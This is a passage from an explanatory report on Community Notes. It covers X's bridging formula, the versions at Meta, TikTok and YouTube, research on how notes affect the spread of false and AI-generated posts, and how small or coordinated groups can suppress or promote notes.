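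The first part is the squared error, which is small when the predictions match the ratings. The rest is a penalty on large values, which keeps a handful of ratings from producing extreme results. In the 2022 version, a note was labeled helpful if its i_n was at least 0.40 and not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. By 2025 the basic rule also required f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5, as Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

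### An example with two camps

In a simple example that leaves out the penalty for now, μ is 0.5, every rater has average generosity (i_u = 0), and raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5.

If the first camp rates a note helpful and the second rates it unhelpful, f_n = 1 and i_n = 0 fit perfectly. The predicted rating is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 for the second. Viewpoint explains all of the approval, so the note stays hidden. If both camps rate the note helpful, the best fit is f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5, which predicts a rating of 1 for everyone regardless of viewpoint, and the note appears.

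When the camps are partly divided, the values fall in between:

| First camp approving | Second camp approving | f_n | i_n | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | Needs more ratings |
| 100% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.3 | Needs more ratings |
| 100% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.4 | Helpful |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 | Helpful |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | −0.5 | Not helpful |

The size of each camp makes no difference here. The note with 90 votes from one side and 10 against it from the other has an i_n of 0, and would stay at 0 if another thousand people from the larger camp approved it. Ballot stuffing is therefore less effective than under majority voting. Someone trying to force a note through needs approval from at least 80% of the other camp, or accounts that have previously rated like members of that camp.

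The same arithmetic makes notes easy to block. A note stays hidden if slightly more than a fifth of one camp reject it, even if everybody else approves. If the camps are equal in size, that is slightly more than a tenth of all raters.

The penalty matters most when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose all the raters so far are from the first camp and approve of the note. The values f_n = 1 and i_n = 0 fit these ratings perfectly, but so do f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5, so the ratings alone can't show whether the note has broad appeal or just suits that camp. Of the perfect fits, the one with the smallest penalty has an i_n of about 0.22, so the note stays hidden. If the penalty on i_n were no heavier than the one on f_n, i_n would be 0.40 and the note would appear with only one camp's support. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on i_n five times heavier because they thought displaying a bad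 note was worse than missing a good one.

Real raters don't divide neatly into two groups, and the algorithm has to estimate their viewpoints at the same time as everything else. It also has little data on people who have rated only a few notes, so Wojcik and colleagues excluded raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.

The researchers tested the new formula against the 84% rule in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw a note chosen under the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, and those who saw a note chosen by the formula were 41% less likely. Democrats found the formula's notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. The 41% figure is probably too high, because the researchers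 used this same survey to pick the formula from several candidates. In their next survey, which used different posts, the formula's notes reduced agreement by 26%.

### Further checks

X runs the calculation twice. After the first round, it drops raters whose judgements too often differed from the provisional results. In the 2022 version, a rater had to match those results at least 66% of the time. Only early ratings counted, so that nobody could score well by copying a verdict. Raters who had written notes also needed at least five helpful notes for each unhelpful one. These rules removed about half of the raters. They exclude careless raters and saboteurs, but they can also exclude honest raters who often disagree with everyone else.

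X has added more checks since then. Its public documentation, including X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), described these in March 2025:

- Every note waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings. If a separate model predicts that a note will soon lose its helpful status, X can hold it back for up to 180 minutes. One of the things this model considers is whether the ratings came in a sudden burst.
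- Raters can tag a note as incorrect. If this tag is surprisingly common among people who would not normally be expected to use it on that note, the note needs a higher score to appear, and X may block it altogether.
- Another calculation looks for agreement that a note is harassing or abusive.
- A note becomes not helpful if at least three raters on each side have judged it and both sides mostly reject it.
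- X runs separate versions of the formula for countries where the programme is well established, for countries where it is new, and for certain topics, then combines the results.

In May 2025, X extended another check, called "post selection similarity", to catch suspicious rating patterns, as BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reported. That November, X announced a trial of a new way to combine ratings after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

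Despite these additions, the basic formula still seems to decide most cases. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted it to X's public ratings. When they compared a note that X had rated helpful with one that it hadn't, the helpful note had the higher i_n about 92% of the time.

### Agreement is not truth

The algorithm measures whether raters with different viewpoints agree that a note is helpful, not whether the note is correct. Helpfulness also covers tone and clarity. The "incorrect" tag comes closest to a test of accuracy, but it too depends on what raters believe. The algorithm therefore keeps a true note hidden if one camp rejects it, and can show a false one if both camps believe it. When judging whether media is AI-generated, people on both sides of politics could easily miss the same convincing fake or wrongly dismiss the same real footage.

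*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) objects that such systems treat facts as something people negotiate. Wojcik and colleagues required agreement because they wanted notes to inform people across the political spectrum, and readers may ignore even an accurate note if it sounds partisan.

Notes on the most divisive subjects are the least likely to appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of notes about the election reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. For notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, the figure was 39%. A note under a fake video of a celebrity selling cryptocurrency is therefore much more likely to appear than one under a fake speech by a candidate. Election notes may also be worse on average, but the formula would hold back even good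 ones if raters split along party lines.

Community Notes also simplifies by using a single number for each viewpoint. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second number, the typical prediction error fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. One number also seems to capture the main political divide well. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the scale, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied.

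But the formula only protects minorities whose disagreement follows that divide. Suppose a note calls a sexual deepfake of a politician harmless satire. Women make up 10% of the raters in each of the two camps, and every man approves of the note while every woman rejects it. Approval is 90% in both camps, which gives an i_n of 0.4, and the note appears. The algorithm would treat this as agreement across viewpoints, even though women, the most likely victims of such images, all rejected the note.

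### Versions at Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta started with X's code and then changed it. Meta (2025) describes one measure for the number of helpful ratings and another for whether they come from people who have disagreed before. A note appears if the combined score is high enough, but Meta doesn't give the threshold. The algorithm also factors in whether raters are likely to differ on similar topics. Doing so might detect some disagreements that a single political scale misses, but outsiders can't check this without Meta's code and ratings.

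Meta's contributors can rate a note only as "helpful" or "not helpful", and every note must include a link. The author of a post can ask for different contributors to review a published note, which stays up in the meantime. A note's status becomes final after two weeks. Contributors can't add notes to adverts or private posts, so they can't correct a deepfake in a paid investment advert.

As of September 2026, Meta had fully launched the programme only in the United States. It was starting tests in 16 Latin American countries, where people could sign up to contribute, but Meta was not yet publishing notes there and still relied on professional fact-checkers.

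TikTok's version, Footnotes, had more than 80,000 contributors in July 2025, according to Truong and colleagues. YouTube began testing notes in the United States in 2024. At first, outside evaluators rated them instead of ordinary users. In September 2026, Miller and colleagues still listed both companies as having adopted the approach.

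## What notes achieve against false and AI-generated posts

Researchers have good evidence of what happens to a false post on X after a note appears under it. They know much less about false posts that never get a note, and almost nothing about notes on sexual fakes.

### After the note appears

Outside researchers can't decide at random which posts get a note, so they have to estimate how far each post would have spread without one. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which contributors had proposed notes. A note became visible on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. The mix was chosen to match the post's growth in views, likes, replies and reposts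 during the last hours before the note. They used the mix's later growth to estimate how the post would have spread without the note.

Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears and 1,200 two days later, while the mix that matched it goes from 1,000 to 1,400. The note has halved the later growth, from 400 reposts to 200, but has reduced the total by only 14%. The average results show the same contrast:

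| | Reduction in growth after the note | Reduction in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Most of the people who would have seen the post still saw it, but they were much less willing to like or share it. The researchers point out that some may still have agreed with the post but not wanted to show it publicly.

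Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, estimated that notes cut reposting by an average of 62% over the 12 hours after they appeared. They used a larger set of 237,677 English posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and a method called difference-in-differences. They paired each post that had a visible note with a similar post that didn't, matching features such as the author's follower count and the post's topic, then compared how reposting changed in the two groups around the time the note appeared. For example, if posts in both groups were getting 100 reposts an hour beforehand and those without a note slowed to 50, a 62% cut would mean that those with a note slowed to 19. The published version of the study puts the reduction at 61.2%, according to JLU Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces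 the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*.

The 46% and 62% figures seem to differ mostly because they cover different periods. Slaughter and colleagues studied March to June 2023, and Chuai and colleagues' monthly estimates for those months range from 46% to 55%. Those monthly estimates rose from about 25% in the programme's first two months to about 70% by June 2024.

Both methods could credit a note with a drop in spread that something else caused. If a newspaper exposes a fake video, people may read the article and stop sharing the video at the same time as raters approve a note that links to the article. Neither team found an unusual drop in spread shortly before notes appeared, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

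Notes also lead some people to delete their posts. This matters for synthetic abuse because deletion removes the picture as well as the claim. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below X's threshold for display. The odds of deletion roughly doubled above the threshold. Notes on either side are probably of similar quality, which suggests that displaying the note caused the increase. If 10 in 100 people would have deleted their posts anyway, about 18 in 100 would do so with a displayed note. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study that found a smaller effect, with people 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public.

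Users don't seem to become more careful after a note corrects one of their posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no detectable drop in the misleading posts they published afterwards.

### How much of the audience comes first

The table from Slaughter and colleagues also shows how late notes arrive. Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of a post's expected spread that was still to come when its note appeared, which is about 25% for reposts and 41% for views.

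Faster notes reduced reposts much more. Total reposts fell by 24.9% for the quickest quarter of notes, which appeared within 12 hours of the post. The reduction was 12.3% for notes that took 12 to 23 hours, 4.3% for those that took 23 to 47 hours, and 0.1% for slower ones. Even in the quickest group, about half of the expected reposts came before the note.

Chuai and colleagues found much the same. Posts typically collected half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours, when only 13.5% of the eventual notes had appeared. The median note appeared 18 hours after the post. As a result, notes reduced total reposts by only about 15%, although the reduction was 62% once they were visible. They calculated that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, the total would have fallen by 53%. That may be too optimistic, since raters would have had to agree when the facts about a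 breaking event are often unclear.

Delays were only slightly shorter by early 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that from January to March, half of the successful notes appeared within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the post, and half within 4 hours and 47 minutes of the note's submission. Most of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone writes the successful note, so faster rating alone would not remove it.

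The delay before notes appear may also explain an apparently contradictory result. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no evidence that expanding the programme reduced engagement with misleading posts. It compared posts from before and after the expansion rather than tracking each post before and after its note. If notes arrive after most of the sharing, they can slow the spread of individual posts but barely change total engagement.

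### False posts that never get a note

Most proposed notes never appear. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, counted 1.5 million notes written up to January 2025. Raters had found 135,000 helpful and 51,000 not helpful, which left about 88% without a verdict.

This doesn't mean that 88% of false posts go uncorrected, because some notes argue that a post is fine as it is, and several notes may compete to correct the same post. In Chuai and colleagues' data, only 10% of notes appeared, but about 15% of posts with proposed notes displayed one. Even the 15% figure leaves out false posts for which nobody proposed a note. To measure coverage, researchers have to collect false posts first and then see which have notes.

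After Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the United States in 2024, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue sampled 50 high-engagement posts that made false or harmful claims about the storms (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). The posts had more than 111 million views in total, and 10% had a visible note. The typical delay was 46 hours, but this is based on only five posts, so it is weak evidence about delays in general. Half of the other posts had proposed notes that never appeared. In a similar sample of 50 popular posts with false claims about the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% had a note.

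Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 posts about the 2024 US elections that it judged misleading and found that 74% displayed no accurate note. In October 2026 NewsGuard said that 93.1% of the false claims it had examined about the US midterm elections had no note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) says that 13 of the posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188 if both figures count posts. The article doesn't explain how NewsGuard chose the posts. At least four of the false claims came from X's owner, Elon Musk, and none of those had a note.

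None of these samples represents false posts in general. The hurricane and shooting posts were unusually popular, so more people had the chance to write and rate notes, which should have increased coverage. But all four samples covered emergencies or politics, where agreement is hard to reach. Coverage is probably better for subjects such as investment scams. Nobody has a reliable figure for X as a whole.

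### Why good evidence isn't enough

A note can fail even when its facts are easy to check, as a rumour in Los Angeles shows. After the city's mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces the claim to a screenshot taken between two updates to the Associated Press's automatic feed. The first update changed the totals for one group of candidates, and the second, 60 seconds later, changed those for the group that included Pratt. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The county had published the results, and the US Attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump administration official, said publicly that the claim was false.

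DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the rumour and eight defended it, but none had appeared by 10 June. A dashboard classed nearly all the corrections as notes on which raters disagreed, rather than notes with too few ratings.

Under X's bridging formula, a fairly small share of one political camp can keep a note hidden, however strong its sources. DiResta argues that supporters of a false claim can in effect veto the correction. Notes may also stay hidden because raters tend to be people who saw the post, and that group may not be politically diverse, but DiResta doubts that this explains the hidden notes on posts with millions of views.

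DiResta chose this case because the notes had failed, so it can't show how often notes fail, but wider data show a similar pattern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that raters approved notes about the 2024 US election less often than other notes, with smaller gaps elsewhere. In the weeks around Britain's 2024 election, 8.2% of election notes appeared, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The figures were 12.8% and 16.8% in France, and 8.6% and 11.9% in Germany. The problem affects both sides of US politics. Of the posts with proposed notes, only 3% of Musk's and less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign ended up with a visible one.

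The Los Angeles screenshot was genuine, but the same raters would judge notes on an AI-made video of someone destroying ballots. The note writers would have to persuade people who already believed there had been fraud.

Professional fact-checkers can check such claims whether or not readers will agree, and note writers often rely on their work. Borenstein and colleagues found links to professional fact-checks in at least 5% of English notes, rising to 7% of those rated helpful. Notes about conspiracy theories and other broad narratives were about twice as likely to contain one. A misleading picture is often easier for amateurs to correct, because a link to the original may be enough.

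### Meta's notes in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first national elections since Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. An AI model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of those.

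Some of these notes corrected posts by politicians, which Meta used to bar its fact-checkers from reviewing. But many others added opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Raters had approved all of them as helpful, so broad approval didn't guarantee that a note corrected anything.

The collection can't show what share of false posts had a note. Meta's public page lists only the notes that appeared in the previous 24 hours, not the proposed notes that failed. Meta told Mantzarlis that an average of 240 notes a day appear across its platforms. Even if each corrected a different false post, that would be a small number for three platforms of this size.

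### AI-made posts that somebody noticed

Notes seem to work at least as well on pictures and videos as on text. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, a note cut later reposts by 51% for posts with a single image, 46% for those with a single video, and 38% for those with only text. The reductions were also especially large when the note's writer had ticked "altered media". That category includes ordinary editing, and other differences between the posts may explain the pattern.

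Three studies have used notes to find AI-made media on X. Corsi and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to September 2023 for terms such as "deepfake" and "synthetic image", then checked the posts by hand. They found 556 posts with AI-made images or videos, which had more than 1.5 billion views in total. A single picture of Musk had 77 million. Fifty-eight percent of the videos were political, and one of the most viewed showed a fake Joe Biden announcing a military draft.

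Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 91,452 posts that had a visible note between January 2023 and January 2025. An AI model identified 4,577 of the posts (5%) as AI-made, based on their notes. These posts got about 11% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10% more views than other misleading posts from similar accounts. They were also more often about entertainment (30%, against 17% of the others). A model rated 10% of the AI-made posts and 11% of the others as highly harmful.

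The 5% figure is uncertain. Three research assistants checked 400 of the posts and judged, on average, that 75% of those labelled AI-made were AI-made, as were 22% of the others. They often disagreed with one another, so their judgements aren't a reliable standard either.

The largest collection is CONVEX, which Chrysidis and colleagues built from notes that mention images or videos. It pairs just over 152,000 notes with their posts and runs to January 2026. AI-made items account for 16% of the image entries and 13% of the video entries. Among the 1% of image posts with the most likes, reposts and replies each month, the share of AI-made posts was on average 56% higher than among all image posts in the collection. For videos it was 25% higher. The popularity of AI-made posts came mostly from likes, while real pictures with false captions provoked more discussion.

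Contributors were slower to write a first note about AI-made posts, but raters were then more likely to agree:

| | AI-made images | Miscaptioned images | AI-made videos | Miscaptioned videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until someone proposed a note | 11.7 hours | 9.4 hours | 11.3 hours | 9.1 hours |
| Posts with a note on which raters reached a verdict | 30.5% | 28.4% | 36.2% | 29.5% |
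| Verdicts that were "helpful" | 69% | 67% | 81% | 71% |

Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI-made media often contain visible flaws that raters can check, and that links to detection tools give raters shared evidence. Those tools are often wrong, so agreement based on them can be mistaken. Raters may also have less reason to divide along party lines if AI-made posts are more often about entertainment, as Drolsbach and Pröllochs found. In that case, the averages in the table may hide a lower rate of agreement on political fakes.

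### The fakes missing from these studies

All three studies can include only the fakes that contributors noticed. Suppose X has 1,000 AI-made fakes, of which 800 are crude and 200 convincing. If contributors write notes on half of the crude ones and 5% of the convincing ones, researchers who start from notes will find 400 crude fakes and only 10 convincing ones. Convincing fakes would make up about 2% of the sample, although they are 20% of the total. The researchers might conclude that AI-made fakes are easy to recognise and agree on because their sample left out most of the difficult ones.

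The same problem could partly explain the popularity of AI-made posts in these studies. If a fake is hard to recognise, many people may have to see it before anyone suspects it and writes a note. The AI-made fakes with notes would then have more views than other misleading posts, even if AI-made fakes in general spread no further. The longer wait for a first note fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

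The samples also leave out deleted posts. Corsi and colleagues found that 89 of the 682 posts they had identified were no longer available, and Chrysidis and colleagues also excluded posts they couldn't open. Since notes encourage authors to delete their posts, the samples miss some of the cases in which a note worked best. They also miss sexual fakes that X removed, so they can't show how common those are.

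Researchers could reduce the problem by checking a random sample of all posts for AI-made media, whether or not anyone had written a note on them. They would still need to recognise the convincing fakes, which neither people nor detection tools can yet do reliably.

### Do notes change what people believe?

Readers may still believe a fake even when they repost it less. *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) tested belief directly in an experiment with 1,018 Dutch adults. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance.

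The researchers used Grok to make ten realistic images. Five exaggerated the effects of climate change, for example by showing the Frisian Islands under water, and five supported false stories about immigration, for example by showing refugees camping in a public park. Each participant saw one image in a mock social media post. A quarter saw it without a label, and the rest saw it with a message that the image was AI-made and the claim misleading. The message was attributed to an AI system, independent fact-checkers or, in the style of a community note, other users. Its wording was otherwise the same, so the experiment tested whether the source mattered.

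Participants then rated how credible the image was and how far they agreed with the false claim, on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Credibility of the image | Agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-check label | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

All three messages lowered both scores slightly, and the note lowered them most. But the differences could have been due to chance, so the researchers couldn't conclude that any of the messages worked overall.

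The results differed by topic. For the immigration images, the note reduced agreement with the false claim from 3.31 to 2.56, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The note also lowered the image's credibility more among people with stronger anti-immigration views, who might have been expected to resist it. None of the messages had a clear effect on the climate images. The immigration result comes from about half of the participants and is one of many comparisons, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

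The mock note was also weaker than a good real one. It labelled the image as AI-made and offered "more information", but gave no explanation or evidence. A note on X might link to a satellite picture of the place or to the original photograph, which could persuade more people. On the other hand, participants had to look at the post for at least 12 seconds, and many people scrolling through a feed would spend less time on it.

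### Notes on intimate images

A note can label a fake nude as AI-generated, which might help a woman whose family or employer thinks the picture is real. But the violation continues, because viewers can still see, save and share the picture. If the note names her to explain that the picture isn't genuine, it also identifies her to strangers.

Writing and rating the note also exposes the person pictured to more people, because about ten contributors may have to look at the picture and rate the note before the note appears. Meanwhile the picture stays up, often for most of a day if the note takes as long as other notes do.

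A late note may attract more viewers to a post. Slaughter and colleagues found that when a note appeared more than 47 hours after the post, later growth in views was 13.6% higher than expected and growth in replies was 27% higher, even though likes and reposts fell. Posts that had few reposts before the note often gained slightly too. The researchers suggest that notes can draw attention to old or little-known posts, but warn that the patterns don't prove cause and effect.

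Their data cover misleading posts in general, and no published study seems to examine notes on intimate images. Still, the finding is worrying for private individuals, because fakes of them may circulate among a few people for days before anyone objects. Each view of a fake nude adds to the violation, even if the viewer also reads the correction.

A note could help with the violation mainly by leading the author to delete the post. Someone who shared the picture carelessly might delete it out of embarrassment, but an author who posted it to humiliate her, or who had already said it was fake, has little reason to.

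A note also doesn't make X remove a post that breaks its rules. De la Fuente and colleagues found undisclosed gambling adverts that stayed up even though contributors had written notes saying they broke X's policies. A contributor who finds a fake nude can do more for the woman it depicts by reporting it and, if possible, telling her than by writing a note, because in the United States the platform has 48 hours to take it down once she asks.

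## How small groups can control which notes appear

The bridging formula guards against large political factions, but a small group can still control whether some notes appear. It can organise to vote down accurate notes on posts it wants to protect, or to get a bad note displayed, such as one that calls genuine footage AI-made. A few people can also decide many outcomes without any plan if they rate far more notes than everyone else.

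The formula makes notes easier to block than to force through, and the best-documented campaigns have tried to hide them.

### Five accounts in a British election

Britain's Conservative Party entered the 2024 general election with more notes that could be removed from its posts than its opponents had. In *Top government politicians more likely to be caught sharing misleading content*, published while the party was still in power, the campaign group Best for Britain counted 73 posts with notes from governing-party accounts and 15 from official opposition accounts. The posts with notes on the party's main account included manipulated videos.

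Indicator later found five accounts that had worked to remove notes from Conservative posts during the election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they were protecting. They also wrote notes arguing that these posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Indicator linked the group to an unusually high loss of visible notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the party and its candidates.

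Nobody has established who ran the accounts. X and the press offices of both main parties didn't respond to Indicator's questions. A sincere Conservative might reject nearly every note on the party's posts, so the 97% figure doesn't prove coordination by itself. The identical wording is stronger evidence, as is the fact that two of the accounts were active almost only during the election. Indicator also says the group's arguments were sometimes right and that some of its attempts failed.

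It is also unclear how many of the notes would have disappeared anyway. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared from public view. The odds were about 18% higher for notes on political posts and 22% higher for notes on posts from verified accounts. Many notes on a prime minister's posts would therefore have disappeared without any campaign. To estimate the group's effect, researchers would have to compare the 84 posts with similar political posts that the five accounts left alone.

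Five accounts can plausibly change whether a note appears when it has few ratings. Suppose all the party's critics and nine of the ten Conservative-leaning raters approve of a note. In the simplified two-camp calculation used earlier, the note scores 0.45, above the 0.40 it needs to appear. If five more Conservative-leaning accounts reject it, approval in that camp falls to nine out of 15, the score drops to 0.30, and the note disappears. But if 90 out of 100 Conservative-leaning raters had approved, the same five accounts would only reduce the score to about 0.43, and the note would stay up. The notes in Chuai and colleagues' data had an average of 183 ratings each, so a group this small could probably change the outcome only for notes that had just appeared or had barely qualified.

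### Calling on followers

Some people organise note ratings in public. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers. Its owner had posted a false story on X about Jacqueline Kennedy using methamphetamine, and a note correcting the story appeared about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The channel then asked subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about 24 hours later the note lost its helpful status. CJR found at least 20 other cases in which Shadow of Ezra or another channel, The General, made similar requests.

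The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, since nearly a third of displayed notes disappear anyway. Only subscribers who had joined Community Notes could vote, and nobody knows how many of them did.

Opponents of a note may not need an organiser, because displaying the note alerts them to it. Chuai and colleagues compared ratings from the four hours before and after each note appeared. The number of ratings jumped by 39% on average when the note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Contributors who usually agreed with the note's writer became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became more hostile. The second group gave only 8% of the ratings in this period.

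The researchers then recalculated the scores without the hostile group's ratings, and the notes that had disappeared gained the most. They conclude that polarised or strategic voting explains the disappearances better than poor note quality does. This evidence isn't conclusive, because leaving out the most critical raters would raise the score of a bad note too. They checked the quality of the websites that notes cited, but not whether each note was true. They also say they can't distinguish personal bias and party loyalty from coordinated manipulation in their data.

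Notes on posts that contained media had about 26% lower odds of disappearing than other notes. This is encouraging for corrections of AI-made pictures and videos, though the researchers didn't examine AI-made media separately.

### How many hostile raters it takes

Truong and colleagues, at Indiana University, tested how many dishonest raters the algorithm can withstand. They couldn't use real data, because nobody knows which raters are dishonest or which notes deserve to appear. Instead, they invented 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and gave each note a true level of helpfulness and a political leaning. The raters produced about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly as on X. The researchers ran X's published algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the correct ones.

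In tests where every rater was honest, the algorithm still hid 30% to 40% of the helpful notes when ratings were as sparse as on X. It hid only 1.3% when every rater judged every note.

The researchers then had some raters act as saboteurs, voting against helpful notes from one political side and otherwise behaving normally. When saboteurs made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm hid every helpful note they targeted and treated the other side's notes much as before. Fewer saboteurs were needed when the honest raters were politically polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. In the worst case, saboteurs making up 5% of raters could hide 90% of the notes they targeted.

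Saboteurs who attacked every helpful note, whatever its politics, could make the system useless when they were only about 12% of raters. X filters out raters who often disagree with the final results. This worked while saboteurs were rare, but once there were enough of them to change the results, their ratings matched those results and the filter no longer removed them.

The simulation may exaggerate the danger. It included the basic formula and this filter, but left out X's other protections, such as its search for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings. The saboteurs could also recognise every note that deserved to appear, and in the main tests they always voted against these notes when they could. Where the figure falls between 5% and 20% depends on how polarised the raters are. The researchers couldn't determine this polarisation from X's data because very different levels of it produced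 the same mix of helpful and unhelpful ratings.

A real group on X could need far fewer accounts than the simulated percentages suggest, because it can concentrate on a few posts, whereas the simulated saboteurs rated notes at random. Five percent of the roughly 1.15 million people who had rated notes by June 2025 is about 58,000, far more than most campaigns could recruit. But the average simulated note had 92 ratings, so 5% to 20% is about five to 18 hostile ratings. A group that cares about only 84 posts could supply that many per note with a handful of accounts, although a few accounts that always vote together are easier to detect.

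Successful suppression may do lasting harm. Truong and colleagues cite *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) for evidence that contributors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. The share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. If ordinary volunteers give up, people with a political or financial reason to stay will make up a larger share of contributors.

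### Getting a bad note displayed

There is much less evidence of organised promotion. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that CheckFirst, a Finnish company, found 153 notes from late 2023 to early 2025 that linked to the Pravda network, a group of hundreds of websites that spread pro-Kremlin material. Most cited the sites to debunk their claims, and about 20 dealt with manipulated media and doctored images.

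The security company Alice says that 12% of notes citing the network supported its content, and that 58% of those showed signs of coordination or deception, such as nearly identical wording. If these rates held for CheckFirst's 153 notes, about 18 would support the network and 10 or 11 of those would look suspicious. That is a tiny share of the programme's more than two million notes, and writing a note isn't enough to get it displayed.

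Small groups can still promote notes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, found that a coordinated group could push some low-quality notes over the display threshold with few ratings. X added protections in response.

### When a few people do most of the rating

Contributors can have a large influence without coordinating. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters gave about 80% of all ratings. They measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gives the same number of ratings and approaches 1 if one person gives them all. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023 and has since stayed at 0.79, so many new contributors have joined without spreading the work more evenly.

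The most active raters also kept returning to posts by the same accounts. Among posts by accounts with a known party leaning, the researchers estimated that a typical rater would eventually judge notes on about 430 different accounts, compared with 970 if they had chosen posts at random.

The researchers also gave each rater a political score. Approving a note that corrected a Republican's post, for example, counted as a vote against Republicans. Raters overall leaned slightly towards the Democrats, while the most active tenth were more polarised and leaned towards the Republicans. The score partly reflects which posts people choose to rate. Someone who approved 50 accurate corrections of Republicans and never looked at a Democrat's post would get the most extreme Democratic score, even if every rating was fair.

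Nudo and colleagues measured the influence of the most active raters by rerunning X's algorithm without them. When they removed the top ten out of 1.3 million, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) no longer qualified for display, and another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status. When they removed the top 10,000, only 69% of the notes classed as "not helpful" in either the original or the new run were classed that way in both. Those 10,000 people are about 0.8% of raters, not 0.007% as the paper states.

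Ten people clearly have a lot of influence, but this doesn't mean they have captured the programme. They gave so many ratings that some notes would probably fail simply because removing those ratings takes away a large amount of evidence. The researchers didn't test removing the same number of ratings from ordinary contributors, which would have shown whether these ten matter more than their volume of work suggests. The researchers also let the algorithm reconsider old notes whose status X normally freezes after two weeks. The 4,587 notes appeared partly because of these raters, and if the notes were accurate, the public benefited from their work.

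Relying on so few people is risky because thousands of outcomes could change if some of the ten lost interest, sold their accounts or took up a cause. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much one person can rate or giving less weight to the most active raters. A strict limit would reduce these raters' influence, but it could also mean that fewer notes appear, since so many are already undecided.

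### A company as the busiest contributor

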